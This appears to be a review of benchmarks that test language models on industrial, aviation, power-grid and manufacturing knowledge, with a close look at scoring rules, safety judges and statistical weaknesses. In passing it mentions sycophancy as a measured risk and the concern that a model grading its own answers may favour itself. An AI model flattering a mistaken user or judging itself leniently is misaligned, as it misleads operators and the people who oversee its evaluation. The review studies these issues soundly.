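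*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) also found that LLM judges can be too generous. Four of the five it tested were more lenient than human experts, and it points out that a lenient judge underestimates the error rate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge setups. The judges classified 96.5% of answers correctly on average, but when answers came close to matching the reference, some models accepted all of them and others accepted none. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, concludes that a judge's severity matters when people use scores as absolute measures. A plant manager who wants to know how many answers out of 100 will be wrong is using scores this way.

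### The Industrial Cognitive Capability Gap

Wang and colleagues also propose a single number for how much worse a model does on the higher levels than on the basic ones. They call it the Industrial Cognitive Capability Gap:

$$\text{ICCG} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of the reasoning and engineering scores}}{\text{mean of the memory and comprehension scores}}.$$

GPT-6-sol scored 0.897 on memory, 0.929 on comprehension, 0.726 on reasoning and 0.762 on engineering. Its gap is therefore

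$$1 - \frac{(0.726 + 0.762)/2}{(0.897 + 0.929)/2} = 1 - \frac{0.744}{0.913} \approx 0.19.$$

GPT-5 scored 0.781, 0.853, 0.604 and 0.843, which gives

$$1 - \frac{0.724}{0.817} \approx 0.11.$$

GPT-6-sol scored higher on both the basic levels (0.913 against 0.817) and the higher ones (0.744 against 0.724), but it has the larger gap because its lead is greater on the basic levels. A manager who took a small gap as a sign of quality would choose the weaker model. The same reasoning would favour Llama-3.1-8B, with a gap of 0.20, over Qwen3-14B, with 0.26, even though Llama got only about half of the basic questions right and Qwen more than three-quarters. The team therefore advises reading the gap together with the scores.

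The gap also depends on the judge. When GPT-6-sol graded the engineering answers, its own gap was 0.175 and GPT-5's was 0.238, so the order reversed. With Qwen3.7-Plus as judge, the two gaps were almost equal, at 0.212 and 0.200.

Comparing the levels is questionable in any case, because a model that knew nothing would score differently on them. It would score about 0.25 on the basic questions by guessing, about 0.09 on the reasoning questions by picking a random combination of two or more options, and 0.1 on the engineering questions, where that is the lowest grade. Its gap would be about 0.6, even though its ability would be the same at every level. If all four levels used single-choice questions, GPT-5's near-perfect engineering score would probably make its gap disappear.

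### Text from documents, not from a plant

The source documents are all public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The team tested for this by looking for runs of words or characters that appeared in both an engineering answer and its source. On average, only 0.09% of the runs in an answer also appeared in the source, so the models were not reciting the documents. The test can't detect knowledge that a model paraphrases, and it doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions.

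IndustrialKnowEval is a closed-book test, which is an odd format for some questions if the model will be used in a plant. One question asks which document sets the principles for metadata about vehicle batteries, and the four options are standard numbers that differ in a digit or two and the year. Thirteen of the 18 models answered incorrectly. An assistant with access to a database of standards could look up the number.

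The questions also describe situations in a sentence or two, while a technician diagnosing a fault has sensor readings, alarms and a maintenance history. Merzouki, Izquierdo and colleagues (2026) built FactoryBench, which tests models on the recorded signals of industrial robots. Wang and colleagues suggest working with companies to turn anonymised work orders, fault reports and alarm sequences into diagnostic cases that take several messages to solve. The grading would include whether the model asks for missing information.

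## Can an answer be largely correct and still unsafe?

Under Wang and colleagues' partial-credit rule, an answer with a factual error gets at most half marks, whether the error concerns the history of electron tubes or the pressure limit of a boiler. In a plant, a wrong pressure limit could kill someone. *IndustryBench*, which a team at Alibaba published in May 2026, treats the two errors differently by having a language model judge every answer twice, once for correctness and once for safety.

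### From 230,000 questions to 2,049

The team started with 13,000 GB/T standards and about 630,000 product records from industrial shopping sites. Sellers often put technical specifications in images, so the team used text-recognition software to read the product pages. Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max then wrote questions and reference answers from these texts, and the team filtered the results in several steps.

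| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max writes questions and answers | about 230,000 |
| Remove near-duplicates | about 180,000 |
| Remove questions that are unclear or hard to grade | 68,868 |
| Search the web for evidence that supports the answer | 20,457 |
| Recheck each figure, standard number and material, and correct the answer | about 9,600 |
| Draw a sample and review it by hand | 2,049 |

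Just over a fifth of the final questions come from GB/T standards and the rest from product records. None has answer options. One is the grinding-workshop operator's question about the vacuum cleaner hose, with "an anti-static hose" as the reference answer. Another asks how much power a fuse holder gives off as heat at 500 amperes, if its contact resistance is 500 micro-ohms. The answer is

$$P = I^2R = 500^2 \times 0.0005 = 125 \text{ watts}.$$

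For the web search, Qwen3-Max wrote three queries per question and received the top five Google results for each query. It then checked whether at least one outside source supported the main claims in the question and answer. It rejected 70.3% of the questions that had passed the earlier filters. The team takes this as a sign that machine-written industrial questions are unreliable when only language models have checked them.

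A question fails this check if its answer is wrong, but also if the answer is true and appears only in a manual that Google has not indexed, so the figure is not an error rate. Reviewers inspected samples of the search decisions, but the team does not report how many of the rejected answers were false.

The search also affects how hard the benchmark is. It kept questions whose answers could be confirmed on the open web, and models learn largely from text found there. Questions about an obscure valve in a plant would probably be harder.

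### Two checks on each answer

The correctness judge is also Qwen3-Max. It compares each answer with the reference answer and gives 3 points if they agree in substance, 2 if the conclusion is right but the reasoning differs or conditions are missing, 1 if the answer is partly right, and 0 if it is wrong. A correct conclusion can earn 3 points without any explanation.

For the safety check, Qwen3-Max also receives the standard or product record behind the question. It is told to flag equipment without the required explosion protection, materials that cannot withstand the pressure or temperature, values that break a mandatory clause, and instructions that leave out a critical step, such as switching off the power. An answer can therefore count as a violation because of something it omits, although the paper mostly describes violations as contradictions of the source.

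If $r_i$ is the correctness score of answer $i$, its final score is

$$s_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if the judge finds no violation,} \\ 0 & \text{if it finds one.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model's four answers score 3, 3, 2 and 1, for a mean of 2.25. If the second answer contains a safety violation, its score drops to 0 and the mean falls by a third, to 1.5.

However, a score can't go below zero, so a completely wrong answer loses nothing more if it is also dangerous. As on an exam, a model presumably gains nothing by admitting that it does not know.

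The safety check also depends on what the source text covers. The answer that names the right hose but also recommends compressed air could pass if its source is a seller's product record that never mentions compressed air, because the judge may have nothing to compare the advice with. Almost four-fifths of the questions come from sellers' product records, so the benchmark probably misses some dangerous advice.

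To test the safety judge, an industry expert labelled 200 answers by the Chinese model GLM-5 as safe or unsafe. The judge had flagged 27 as unsafe. The expert agreed on 24 and found no violations that the judge had missed. This is a good result, though it comes from one expert, one model and only 24 confirmed violations.

The judge wrongly flagged three (1.7%) of the 176 answers that the expert considered safe. This error matters mainly for models with few violations.

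The expert also graded 198 GLM-5 answers for correctness and gave them 2.34 points on average. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave them 2.20, so it is somewhat strict. Grades for single answers are less certain. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded all the answers of six models, the three judges agreed exactly on 61% of them and were two or more points apart on 8%.

### What the 17 models scored

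The team tested 17 models in February 2026 without giving them documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final score, 2.083 out of 3. The next table shows six of the models. The last column shows the average score of each model's flagged answers before the judge set them to zero. It is calculated from the published figures by dividing the points the model lost to violations by its share of flagged answers.

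| Model | Score before safety check | Answers flagged | Final score | Rank before and after | Average score of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.253 | 12.5% | 2.083 | 1 → 1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.231 | 14.3% | 2.073 | 2 → 2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.131 | 2.8% | 2.071 | 6 → 3 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.174 | 17.2% | 1.929 | 3 → 10 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.113 | 14.4% | 1.807 | 8 → 13 | 2.1 |
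| Qwen3-32B | 1.664 | 20.7% | 1.394 | 17 → 17 | 1.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show that an answer can be largely correct and still unsafe. The judge flagged about 295 of the model's answers as dangerous, and these scored 2.1 on average for correctness. The average could be that high only if more than half of them scored 2 or 3, so at least 160 answers reached the right conclusion but contained something flagged as dangerous. Some flags will be false alarms, but only about 30 at the rate the expert found.

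Qwen3.6-Plus had almost the same share of flagged answers as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lost only half as many points, because most of its flagged answers would have earned few points anyway. The final score therefore measures safe and correct answers, but it is a poor guide to how often a model gives dangerous ones.

The top of the ranking has the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are 0.012 points apart, and the team's statistical comparison cannot reliably separate the first four models. But the judge flagged about 256 of Gemini's answers as unsafe and about 57 of GPT-5.4's. A manager worried about accidents should prefer GPT-5.4, although it ranks third. Its true violation rate may be lower than the measured 2.8%. If the judge wrongly flags 1.7% of safe answers, more than half of GPT-5.4's violations are false alarms.

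Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, fell the furthest. It had the third-highest score for correctness and dropped seven places after the safety check.

The team reports an overall violation rate of 13.8%, but the 17 published rates average 12.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Violations were more common on questions about safety and compliance (22.3%) and fault diagnosis (18.2%).

A few other published figures conflict. After the safety check, Kimi K2.5 supposedly got full marks on 59.8% of the questions and at least 2 points on 71.5%. Those shares would give it a final score of at least 2.03, so the team may have calculated them before the check. The leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with full marks on 54.2% of the questions, but its results for easy, medium and hard questions add up to 58.4%. The final scores are probably sound, because they agree with the breakdown by difficulty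 for the models in question.

(The February date is also uncertain for one model. The paper cites an April 2026 announcement for Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba makes, so the team may have had early access.)

### Standards and terminology

The benchmark divides its questions into seven areas, and all 17 models scored lowest in standards and terminology. A typical question asks how to draw gear teeth when the cutting plane of a section view passes through the gear's axis. The convention is to leave them unsectioned. The models averaged 1.462 in this area and 2.206 on questions about how industrial processes work, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst models on the whole benchmark.

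The team suggests that exact clauses and specialised terms are rarer in web text than descriptions of processes. The questions may also be harder, and it isn't possible to tell from the results which explanation is right. Either way, a plant that mainly wants help with standards should expect considerably worse answers than a model's overall score suggests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro translated all the questions into English, Russian and Vietnamese, and the team tested eight models on the translations. Standards and terminology remained the weakest area in all four languages, so the Chinese wording is not the main cause of that weakness.

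All eight models did better in every translation than in the original Chinese, by an average of 0.128 points in English. Translation can make a vague question clearer, and the safety judge, which compared the translated answers with the Chinese source text, may have been worse at detecting violations across languages. The gains therefore don't necessarily mean that models know Chinese standards better in English.

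### Thinking longer

Many models can reason at length before they answer, which providers call thinking mode. The team ran 13 of the models with and without it, and 12 had a lower final score with it. The exception, Claude Opus 4.6, gained a negligible 0.016 points. The judges received only the final answers, so the models did not lose points for anything in their reasoning.

Thinking hardly changed correctness. Before the safety check, the 13 models averaged 2.095 without thinking and 2.094 with it, but the points they lost to violations rose from 0.150 to 0.323 on average. GLM-5 became clearly more accurate with thinking, rising from 1.947 to 2.132, but it lost so many points to violations that its final score fell from 1.811 to 1.724. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about as many points to violations with thinking as without it, and its final score fell because its answers were less accurate.

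The team attributes this to the longer final answers that thinking produces. In the team's three published examples, the model reaches a correct answer and then adds a recommendation or technical detail that conflicts with the source on safety.

This is plausible, but the team presents it only as a possible explanation. It does not report how long the answers were, and it did not test whether thinking at length and then answering briefly avoids the problem. That test would show whether the thinking or the length of the answer causes the harm. If length is the cause, a plant could keep thinking mode on and limit answers to a sentence or two.

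The judge could also be part of the cause. A long answer contains many details that a short source text does not cover, and the judge might flag some of them even though they are true. The expert's sample does little to rule this out, because it probably came from GLM-5's default mode. The judge flagged 13.5% of the sample, close to the 12.2% it flagged across all the model's default answers.

In other studies, thinking has made little consistent difference to correctness. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) compared 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code and found no significant gain in accuracy from thinking modes. Wang and colleagues report that the effect of step-by-step reasoning depended on the model, the level of question and the language. A plant would have to test thinking mode on its own questions for both safety and accuracy.

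### One model in several roles

Qwen3-Max wrote the questions, filtered them, graded the answers and checked their safety. It was also one of the 17 models tested, and eight of the others come from the same company, so favouritism is a concern here too.

The team found no sign of strong favouritism in the correctness grades. Qwen3-Max agreed with the other two judges about as often on answers by Qwen models as on answers by others, and it ranked itself eighth. But no second model repeated the safety check, in which Qwen3-Max flagged 5.1% of its own answers, a lower rate than for any other model except GPT-5.4. Its answers may really have been safer. Some other Qwen models had very high rates, so it was not lenient with the whole family. The expert examined only GLM-5's answers, so that sample does not test whether Qwen3-Max was lenient with itself.

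Using one model throughout could also have affected the questions. If Qwen3-Max misread a technical term in the source, it could have missed the error during its own screening. The web searches and human reviews reduce this risk, but the team acknowledges that some effect may remain.

Fault diagnosis and engineering calculation, two of the areas closest to daily work in a plant, have only 31 and 22 questions. If scores on the fault-diagnosis questions vary as much as on the whole benchmark, a model's average on them has a margin of error of about 0.45 points. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both scored 2.419 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.909, but that difference could easily be chance. The benchmark's questions come from standards and shopping sites, so many are about choosing a product and few are about a machine that has stopped.

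There is no human score for comparison either. The team argues that a fair one would be hard to get, because experts look things up when they answer such questions and forbidding this would be unrealistic. That is a good reason not to test people without documents, but it would still be useful to test experienced buyers and models with the same documents. Without that comparison, a final score of 2.083 does not show whether a model is better or worse than the person it would assist.

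### Letting the model look things up

All these scores come from models tested without access to documents. The team calls them a "lower bound on operational reliability", reasoning that a model with documents should make fewer mistakes. *ORQA* (2026), a test of occupational knowledge, gives this some support. It found many wrong answers that a model with web search could have avoided, and one of its hard questions for toolmakers depends on a specific machine-safety document.

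The gain from giving a model documents depends on finding the right ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured this in medicine. High-risk errors appeared in 12.0% of answers when the models had no documents to consult, 2.6% when the testers supplied the correct evidence, and 9.6% when a standard search system had to find it. A more elaborate search system was slightly more accurate than the standard one (78.1% against 76.0%) but made high-risk errors slightly more often (10.3%).

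Searching can even make answers worse. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GridCodex*, tested a Huawei system on 148 questions about grid codes, the rules for connecting equipment to a power grid and running the grid. With a basic search of the codes, answer quality fell from 0.798 to 0.759 on Hong Kong's rules and from 0.602 to 0.519 on the Dutch ones, though it rose slightly on those of the European Union and Bangladesh. In every region, the search's 30 best matches contained the necessary information for at most 18% of the questions.

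Shi and colleagues then improved the search. Their system first looks up the technical terms in the question, adds their definitions, and translates the question into English, the main language of the codes. It also groups and summarises related passages so the search can find rules scattered over several sections. Answer quality rose to between 0.843 and 0.946. These scores combine accuracy, completeness and usefulness, so they are not shares of correct answers. The same Qwen model also wrote and graded the answers. Still, the comparison shows that a closed-book score is a lower bound on performance with search only if the search works.

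Errors also remain when a system searches a small set of well-chosen documents. In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) gave small GPT-5 models access to American safety regulations and machine manuals. They compared 24 combinations of model and search method on 60 questions about an industrial robot arm that works next to people. The best combination answered 52 correctly (86.66%) and eight incorrectly. The researchers did not test the models without documents, so the gain from searching is unknown.

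### A newer model and a stricter rule

The most recent IndustryBench result appears to be for *IndustryLLM*, a model that the same Alibaba team released in September 2026. The team further trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on standards, technical documents and purchasing records. In thinking mode, it reached a final score of 2.030, compared with 1.637 for Alibaba's general-purpose version. It lost 0.090 points to violations, compared with 0.358 for the general-purpose version. Specialised training may therefore reduce the harm that the team found in thinking mode.

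However, the team says that the result is not a blind test, because it had used the benchmark to find the model's weaknesses during development. It removed exact copies of the questions and overlapping text from the training data, but paraphrases could remain. The improvement on a plant's own questions is likely to be smaller. No IndustryBench score seems to exist for GPT-6-sol, the strongest model in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

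*IndustryLLM* also argues that training cannot replace evidence about a particular product. Training may teach a model what a certificate means, but not whether a seller's pump has one. The paper therefore proposes that a purchasing system built around the model classify each of the buyer's firm requirements as satisfied, violated or unknown, and recommend a product only if valid, up-to-date evidence shows that every requirement is satisfied. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the requirement counts as unknown, and the system must search further, ask the buyer or decline to answer.

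In one real request, a buyer asked for M10×35 bolts, which are 35 mm long, but also said they had to be 50 mm long. A model that picks one of the two lengths has an even chance of ordering the wrong bolts. The proposed system would mark the length as unknown and ask the buyer. The team has measured parts of this process, such as how well the model turns requests into lists of requirements, but not whether the complete system recommends suitable products.

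## What do tests built for a single sector add?

IndustryBench and IndustrialKnowEval each cover several industries, so their questions can't depend on a particular plant, machine or manual. Much of what workers need to know does. An aircraft mechanic may need the location of one component in one type of aircraft, and the right answer for an Airbus can be wrong for a Gulfstream. A test for a single sector can include such questions. It can also draw on the sector's manuals, drawings and fault records, and ask a model to complete a whole task, such as tracing a fault to its cause after several failed repairs.

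The Chinese single-sector tests of 2024 and 2025 consist mainly of knowledge questions. Tests of actual work tasks are mostly newer, and those with the most detailed results are in English.

### Aircraft maintenance

In *CAMB* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues test knowledge of civil aviation maintenance, using textbooks, exams, troubleshooting manuals and records of past faults. The largest part has 7,969 multiple-choice questions, of which 6,974 concern specific aircraft. One question asks which of four aircraft compartments contains a DC power control component.

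The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct, answered 68.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored 82.5% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320, a very common airliner, and 54.4% on those of the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. After correction for guessing, these scores are about 77% and 39%. A general exam suite could not have revealed this gap. But the test is closed-book, so a model with access to the manuals might do much better.

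Step-by-step reasoning made little difference on the aircraft questions, though it generally raised scores on nine CMMLU subjects that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison. They suspect that the models lacked the knowledge to reason with.

In another task, the model decides whether a fault matches an entry from a troubleshooting manual. The scores are easy to misread because three-quarters of the 5,984 pairs do not match, so a model that always answered "no match" would score 75%. Eight of the 13 model versions scored lower.

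The most distinctive part of the benchmark is a set of 50 real troubleshooting cases from Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Each case is a tree, with the reported fault at the root, possible causes on the branches, and the true cause at the end of one branch. At each level of the tree, the model receives the history so far and proposes the next likely causes.

In one case, a crew reported that the weather radar showed clouds in a clear sky. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver. At a later stop they found burn marks and replaced the antenna and drive unit, but four days after the first report another crew complained about the radar. At this point, the model has to name up to five likely causes. Five days later, the mechanics moved the transceiver to another aircraft and the fault moved with it. An exam question can hardly reproduce a case where the evidence arrives in stages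 and a part that has already been replaced may still be at fault.

The models scored between 26% and 58% on the fault trees. With only 50 cases, the best score has a margin of error of about 14 points. It is also unclear who graded the answers, because the main text describes human graders and the appendix contains a grading prompt for GPT-4o.

### Aircraft manufacturing, with a penalty for guessing

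*LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of language models run by the manufacturer Chengdu Aircraft. A Gemini model wrote about 7,500 questions from textbooks and industry guidelines. Each question has six options, and more than one can be correct. The team scored 11 models on 2,480 of the questions, which cover assembly, materials and structural steel.

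A model gains one point for each correct option it selects, loses three for each wrong one, and gets nothing for an option it leaves out. If a model believes that an option is correct with probability $p$, selecting it brings an expected

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points, which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%. Unlike an ordinary exam score, this rule rewards a model for selecting only what it is fairly sure of. (The paper does not mention whether the models knew the rule.)

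The penalty separates models with similar accuracy. GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus selected exactly the right options on 44.0% and 43.8% of the questions, but GPT-4o averaged 0.98 points per question and GLM-4-Plus only 0.55. GLM-4-Plus must have selected more wrong options, fewer right ones, or both. On materials, three models had negative averages and would have scored higher by selecting nothing.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 50.8%, but another Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have favoured it. Experts reviewed only about 300 of the 7,500 questions, and the team does not report how many of those were faulty. A second Gemini model's reported score of 13.88% on assembly is meaningless, because it is exactly the share of the model's replies that the scoring script could read (222 out of 1,600).

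### Power grids and buildings

*ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test for power dispatch, the work of matching electricity supply to demand from minute to minute. It evaluates eight models on factuality, logicality, stability, fairness, security and expressiveness. These six categories divide into 24 finer measures, several of which general exam suites lack. One is miscalibration, or being more or less confident than the model should be. Another is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, which could be dangerous if a senior dispatcher misreads a situation.

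The published examples are less specialised than their headings. One question is which city first had an electrically lit centre. GPT-3.5 answered Cleveland in 1879, which the team marked as misinformation because Wikipedia names Wabash, Indiana, in 1880. Neither answer would help anyone run a power grid, and the later date is not obviously correct.

A developer can use a single-sector test to compare a new model with existing ones. *GAIA* (2024) does this for a model trained for power dispatch, whose largest version beat GPT-3.5 on most measures and scored slightly below GPT-4. But GPT-4 also graded the comparison, including its own answers.

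In construction, *MMArch* (2026) distinguishes tests of reading drawings, tests of professional knowledge, and tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The Chinese example, *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Tongji University and a Shanghai design institute, is a text-only test of how well models know building codes. The similarly named *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) has agents work with construction drawings, combine information from several sheets and coordinate parts of a project. Building codes matter to a designer, but many mistakes on a site come from drawings that contradict each other, and a text-only test can't show whether a model would notice.

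### Inspecting parts

Quality inspectors look at objects, which no text benchmark includes. Jian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, tested 18 models on about 12,000 samples made from photographs and 3D scans of parts such as screws, nuts and pneumatic connectors. Every question is multiple-choice. There are three tasks:

| Task | What the model has to find | Chance | Best score without examples | Best score with solved examples |
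|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (photos) | the part that does not belong in the batch | 25.0% | 76.2% | 85.2% |
| Assembly (photos) | the part that does not fit the assembly | 29.5% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Surface inspection (scans) | a crack, cut, dent or deformation, or no defect | 20.0% | 28.3% | 47.1% |

The surface results look alarming, but the test was artificial. It used scans of real parts with simulated defects, and the models saw front, side and top views made from the scans instead of photographs. Models might do better or worse on real cracks under factory lighting.

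Models were better at spotting the wrong kind of part than the right kind in the wrong size. In a plant, people may also find the size error harder to catch. Jian and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a lack of manufacturing knowledge rather than poor visual perception. In a separate check, Gemini 3 Flash matched labelled parts to their positions in a photo 98.9% of the time. In another, four of the five models could usually identify the part missing from an assembly, but all five struggled when it was a flat washer.

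This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Finding a labelled part is easier than judging whether it is an M10 or an M12 nut, so a model could pass the first check and still be unable to see the difference in size. A plant could fix missing knowledge with better training data, but if the model can't see small differences, the plant may need a better camera or a measuring device.

In one trial, training a small model with 3 billion parameters on screws almost doubled its accuracy on nuts, to about 54%. This matched a model 78 times its size, but it is still low, so the trial is better evidence for specialised training than for using either model on a production line.

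### From an alarm to a repair

Many plants already have monitoring software that raises an alarm when sensor readings meet certain conditions, and a technician then has to decide what to check. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can help with that decision. The team, mostly from IBM, started with 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 kinds of equipment. Each rule combines sensor conditions with actions to consider when the alarm goes off. Most of the questions built from these rules concern air-handling units, which ventilate buildings, so the benchmark is closer to facility maintenance than to steelmaking.

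A rule might require a running fan and either a high temperature or a low flow. The team's software splits this into two situations, a running fan with high temperature and a running fan with low flow, and writes questions about each. This produced 6,690 questions from the 118 rules. The wrong options come from other rules, so the test seldom requires choosing between two sensible checks, as technicians often must.

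Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 73.6%, but its score fell to 59.8% when the questions had ten options instead of four. On this harder version, 14 of the 29 models did worse than a simple program that picks the option whose wording most resembles the question.

The most worrying result came when the team swapped "above" and "below" in the conditions, so that the old action no longer followed from the readings, and added "none of the above" to the options. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old action on 63% of the questions. The eight models in this test each chose "none of the above" at most 24% of the time. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the general pattern of a rule without checking its conditions. A technician whose machine is too cold could therefore get the standard advice for one that is overheating.

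Nine practitioners averaged only 45.0% on a sample of the questions. The team takes this as proof that the questions need specialist knowledge. It could also mean that some answers reflect one group of engineers' arbitrary rules, which other competent engineers would not follow. A model that disagrees with such a rule has not made a mistake.

Generating many questions from a few rules also makes the benchmark look larger than it is. Of the 6,690 questions, 5,180 ask for the best action, about 44 per rule. If a model gets one question from a rule right, it usually gets the others right as well. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by

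$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per rule and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. Here $\rho$ is 0.896, which gives

$$1 + 43 \times 0.896 \approx 39.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5180}{39.5} \approx 131.$$

The 5,180 questions provide about as much evidence as 131 independent ones. The four best models have scores too close for the test to rank them. Few benchmark teams publish this calculation, and the same problem may affect other tests that generate many questions from each source.

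The team also added up the estimated savings for each rule a model handled correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first by this measure, although Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. A plant could similarly weight its own questions by the cost of a wrong answer.

### Adding a language model to a working tool

Plants that already have a good diagnostic program may want a language model to read its output along with the sensor data and make the final diagnosis. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether this improves the diagnosis. The main test used 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. The diagnostic program was a fairly simple statistical model trained on other runs.

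Seven language models averaged 64.7% accuracy when they diagnosed the runs alone and 77.4% when they also received the specialist's diagnosis. The specialist alone reached 83.3%, so adding one of these language models would, on average, have made a plant's diagnoses worse. But the language models and the specialist made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 92.8% of the time.

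Kim counted how the combination went wrong. In 295 cases, the specialist was right and the language model had been wrong on its own, and the language model ignored the correction in almost half of them. Wrong advice was a smaller problem. Two changes to the instructions moved the errors from one kind to the other without raising the accuracy:

| Instructions to the language model | Accuracy | Correct advice ignored | Wrong advice that spoiled a right answer |
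|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Told to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Also shown its own earlier diagnosis | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the corrections it needed but gave up three-quarters of its own right answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all its right answers but accepted none of the corrections.

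The standard instructions probably contributed to the result, because they described the specialist's diagnosis as a prior expectation and not as physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough errors to study, and the process was simulated, so the study doesn't show that a language model always harms a good tool. It does give a plant a sensible test, comparing the combined system with the existing tool alone. A developer who reported only the gain from 64.7% to 77.4% would hide the loss relative to the specialist alone.

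### Who runs the tests

Chengdu Aircraft compared only models made by others, so it had little reason to favour any of them. In other cases, the same organisations make both the test and the model. The Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics and iFLYTEK developed ChemELLM, a chemical engineering model, and ChemEBench, a benchmark for it. *From lab to fab* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChemELLM came first with 72.90 points, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 70.33.

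The benchmark has 2,835 questions on 101 tasks, including 610 questions on equipment such as reactors, pumps and dryers, and some on safety regulations and fire protection. Its three levels cover basic knowledge, advanced knowledge (mostly the names and properties of molecules) and professional skills. DeepSeek-R1 led on basic knowledge. ChemELLM led by at least 22 points on questions about molecules but by only 1.23 on professional skills, which could easily be chance. The professional questions can have added at most 1.23 points to ChemELLM's overall lead of 2.57, so more than half of that lead must come from the questions about molecules, and the two models were about equal for someone running a chemical plant.

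ChemELLM's training also included 1.24 million practice questions in the same five formats as the test and on much the same topics. The description of the benchmark does not mention a check for overlap between the practice and test questions. Even without any overlap, ChemELLM was the only model in the comparison that had been trained for this kind of exam.

The vendor of another model, IndustryGPT, tested it on industrial questions selected from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions. This is better than writing its own questions, but the vendor still chose which ones to use and ran the test. A company's test is more convincing when its own models do badly, as IBM's did on its DiagnosticIQ benchmark. Its two Granite models scored 59.5% and 53.2%, far behind the leaders.

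An outside evaluator could remove this conflict of interest. SuperCLUE describes itself as an independent third-party evaluator, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*. It has an industrial test, SuperCLUE-Industry, but has not published enough about it for others to reproduce the results, so buyers cannot check its questions or grading.

An outside examiner can also set an unhelpful pass mark. SuperCLUE's general report of October 2024 treated 60 out of 100 as the threshold for above-standard performance because most models scored between 55 and 60. A plant needs a threshold based on the consequences of a wrong answer rather than on how well other models perform.

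In January 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other government bodies published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The document supports building a benchmark system for large models, with "authoritative rankings" and results at regular intervals, so that developers keep improving their models. It also calls for technical standards on the use of AI and rules for classifying, evaluating and assessing AI systems in industry.

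These passages set no minimum accuracy and no limit on dangerous answers, and leave the details to standards committees and later rules. The targets for 2027 include 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical uses, which measure adoption. The emphasis on rankings may also be a weakness, because a ranking does not include a failure rate. Later standards could still require developers to report failure rates, and the regular results the ministry wants would then be useful to plants too.

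### Cost, small samples, ageing and secrecy

Expert time limits the size of these tests. Suppose an experienced mechanic needs two hours to write up and check one troubleshooting case. The 50 cases in CAMB would take 100 hours. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many cases, or 400 hours, and the test would still cover only two families of aircraft. Most sectors cannot spare their best people for that long. A company that pays for a test may also not want to share the results with its competitors.

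Automatic generation reduces the cost, but by less than you would expect from the number of questions. DiagnosticIQ, for example, has only 131 effective questions. Reusing existing material often saves more. Zhang and colleagues drew many of their questions from existing exams, and a plant that trains its own operators probably has exam papers and accident reports it could use the same way.

Small tests can also be enough for some decisions. If the best model gets 58% on 50 real fault cases, its true rate on similar cases is very unlikely to be above 75%, so a manager can rule out letting it diagnose faults alone. A small test is much less useful for confirming that a model is good enough, because rare failures may not appear in it.

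Sector-specific tests become outdated as newer models replace the ones tested. The newest models in the CAMB comparison, for example, date from July 2025. The correct answers can also change. Liu, Cui and colleagues describe a model that recommended nickel plating for titanium aircraft fasteners, which they say a Chinese aviation standard has prohibited since December 2023 because the process can make the metal brittle. An older question with nickel plating as its answer would now mark a dangerous recommendation as correct. If a test records the edition of the standard behind each answer, its maintainers know which questions to review when a new edition appears. Publishing a test makes new models easy to score but risks contamination.

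Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle, because fault records reveal how often a company's machines fail and process data can reveal how it makes its products. Researchers therefore rely on available data. The chemical plant in Kim's study is a simulation first described in 1993. The study's only data from commercial factory equipment are 20 cases from semiconductor records that researchers analysed in 1999, too few to measure how well a model diagnoses faults.

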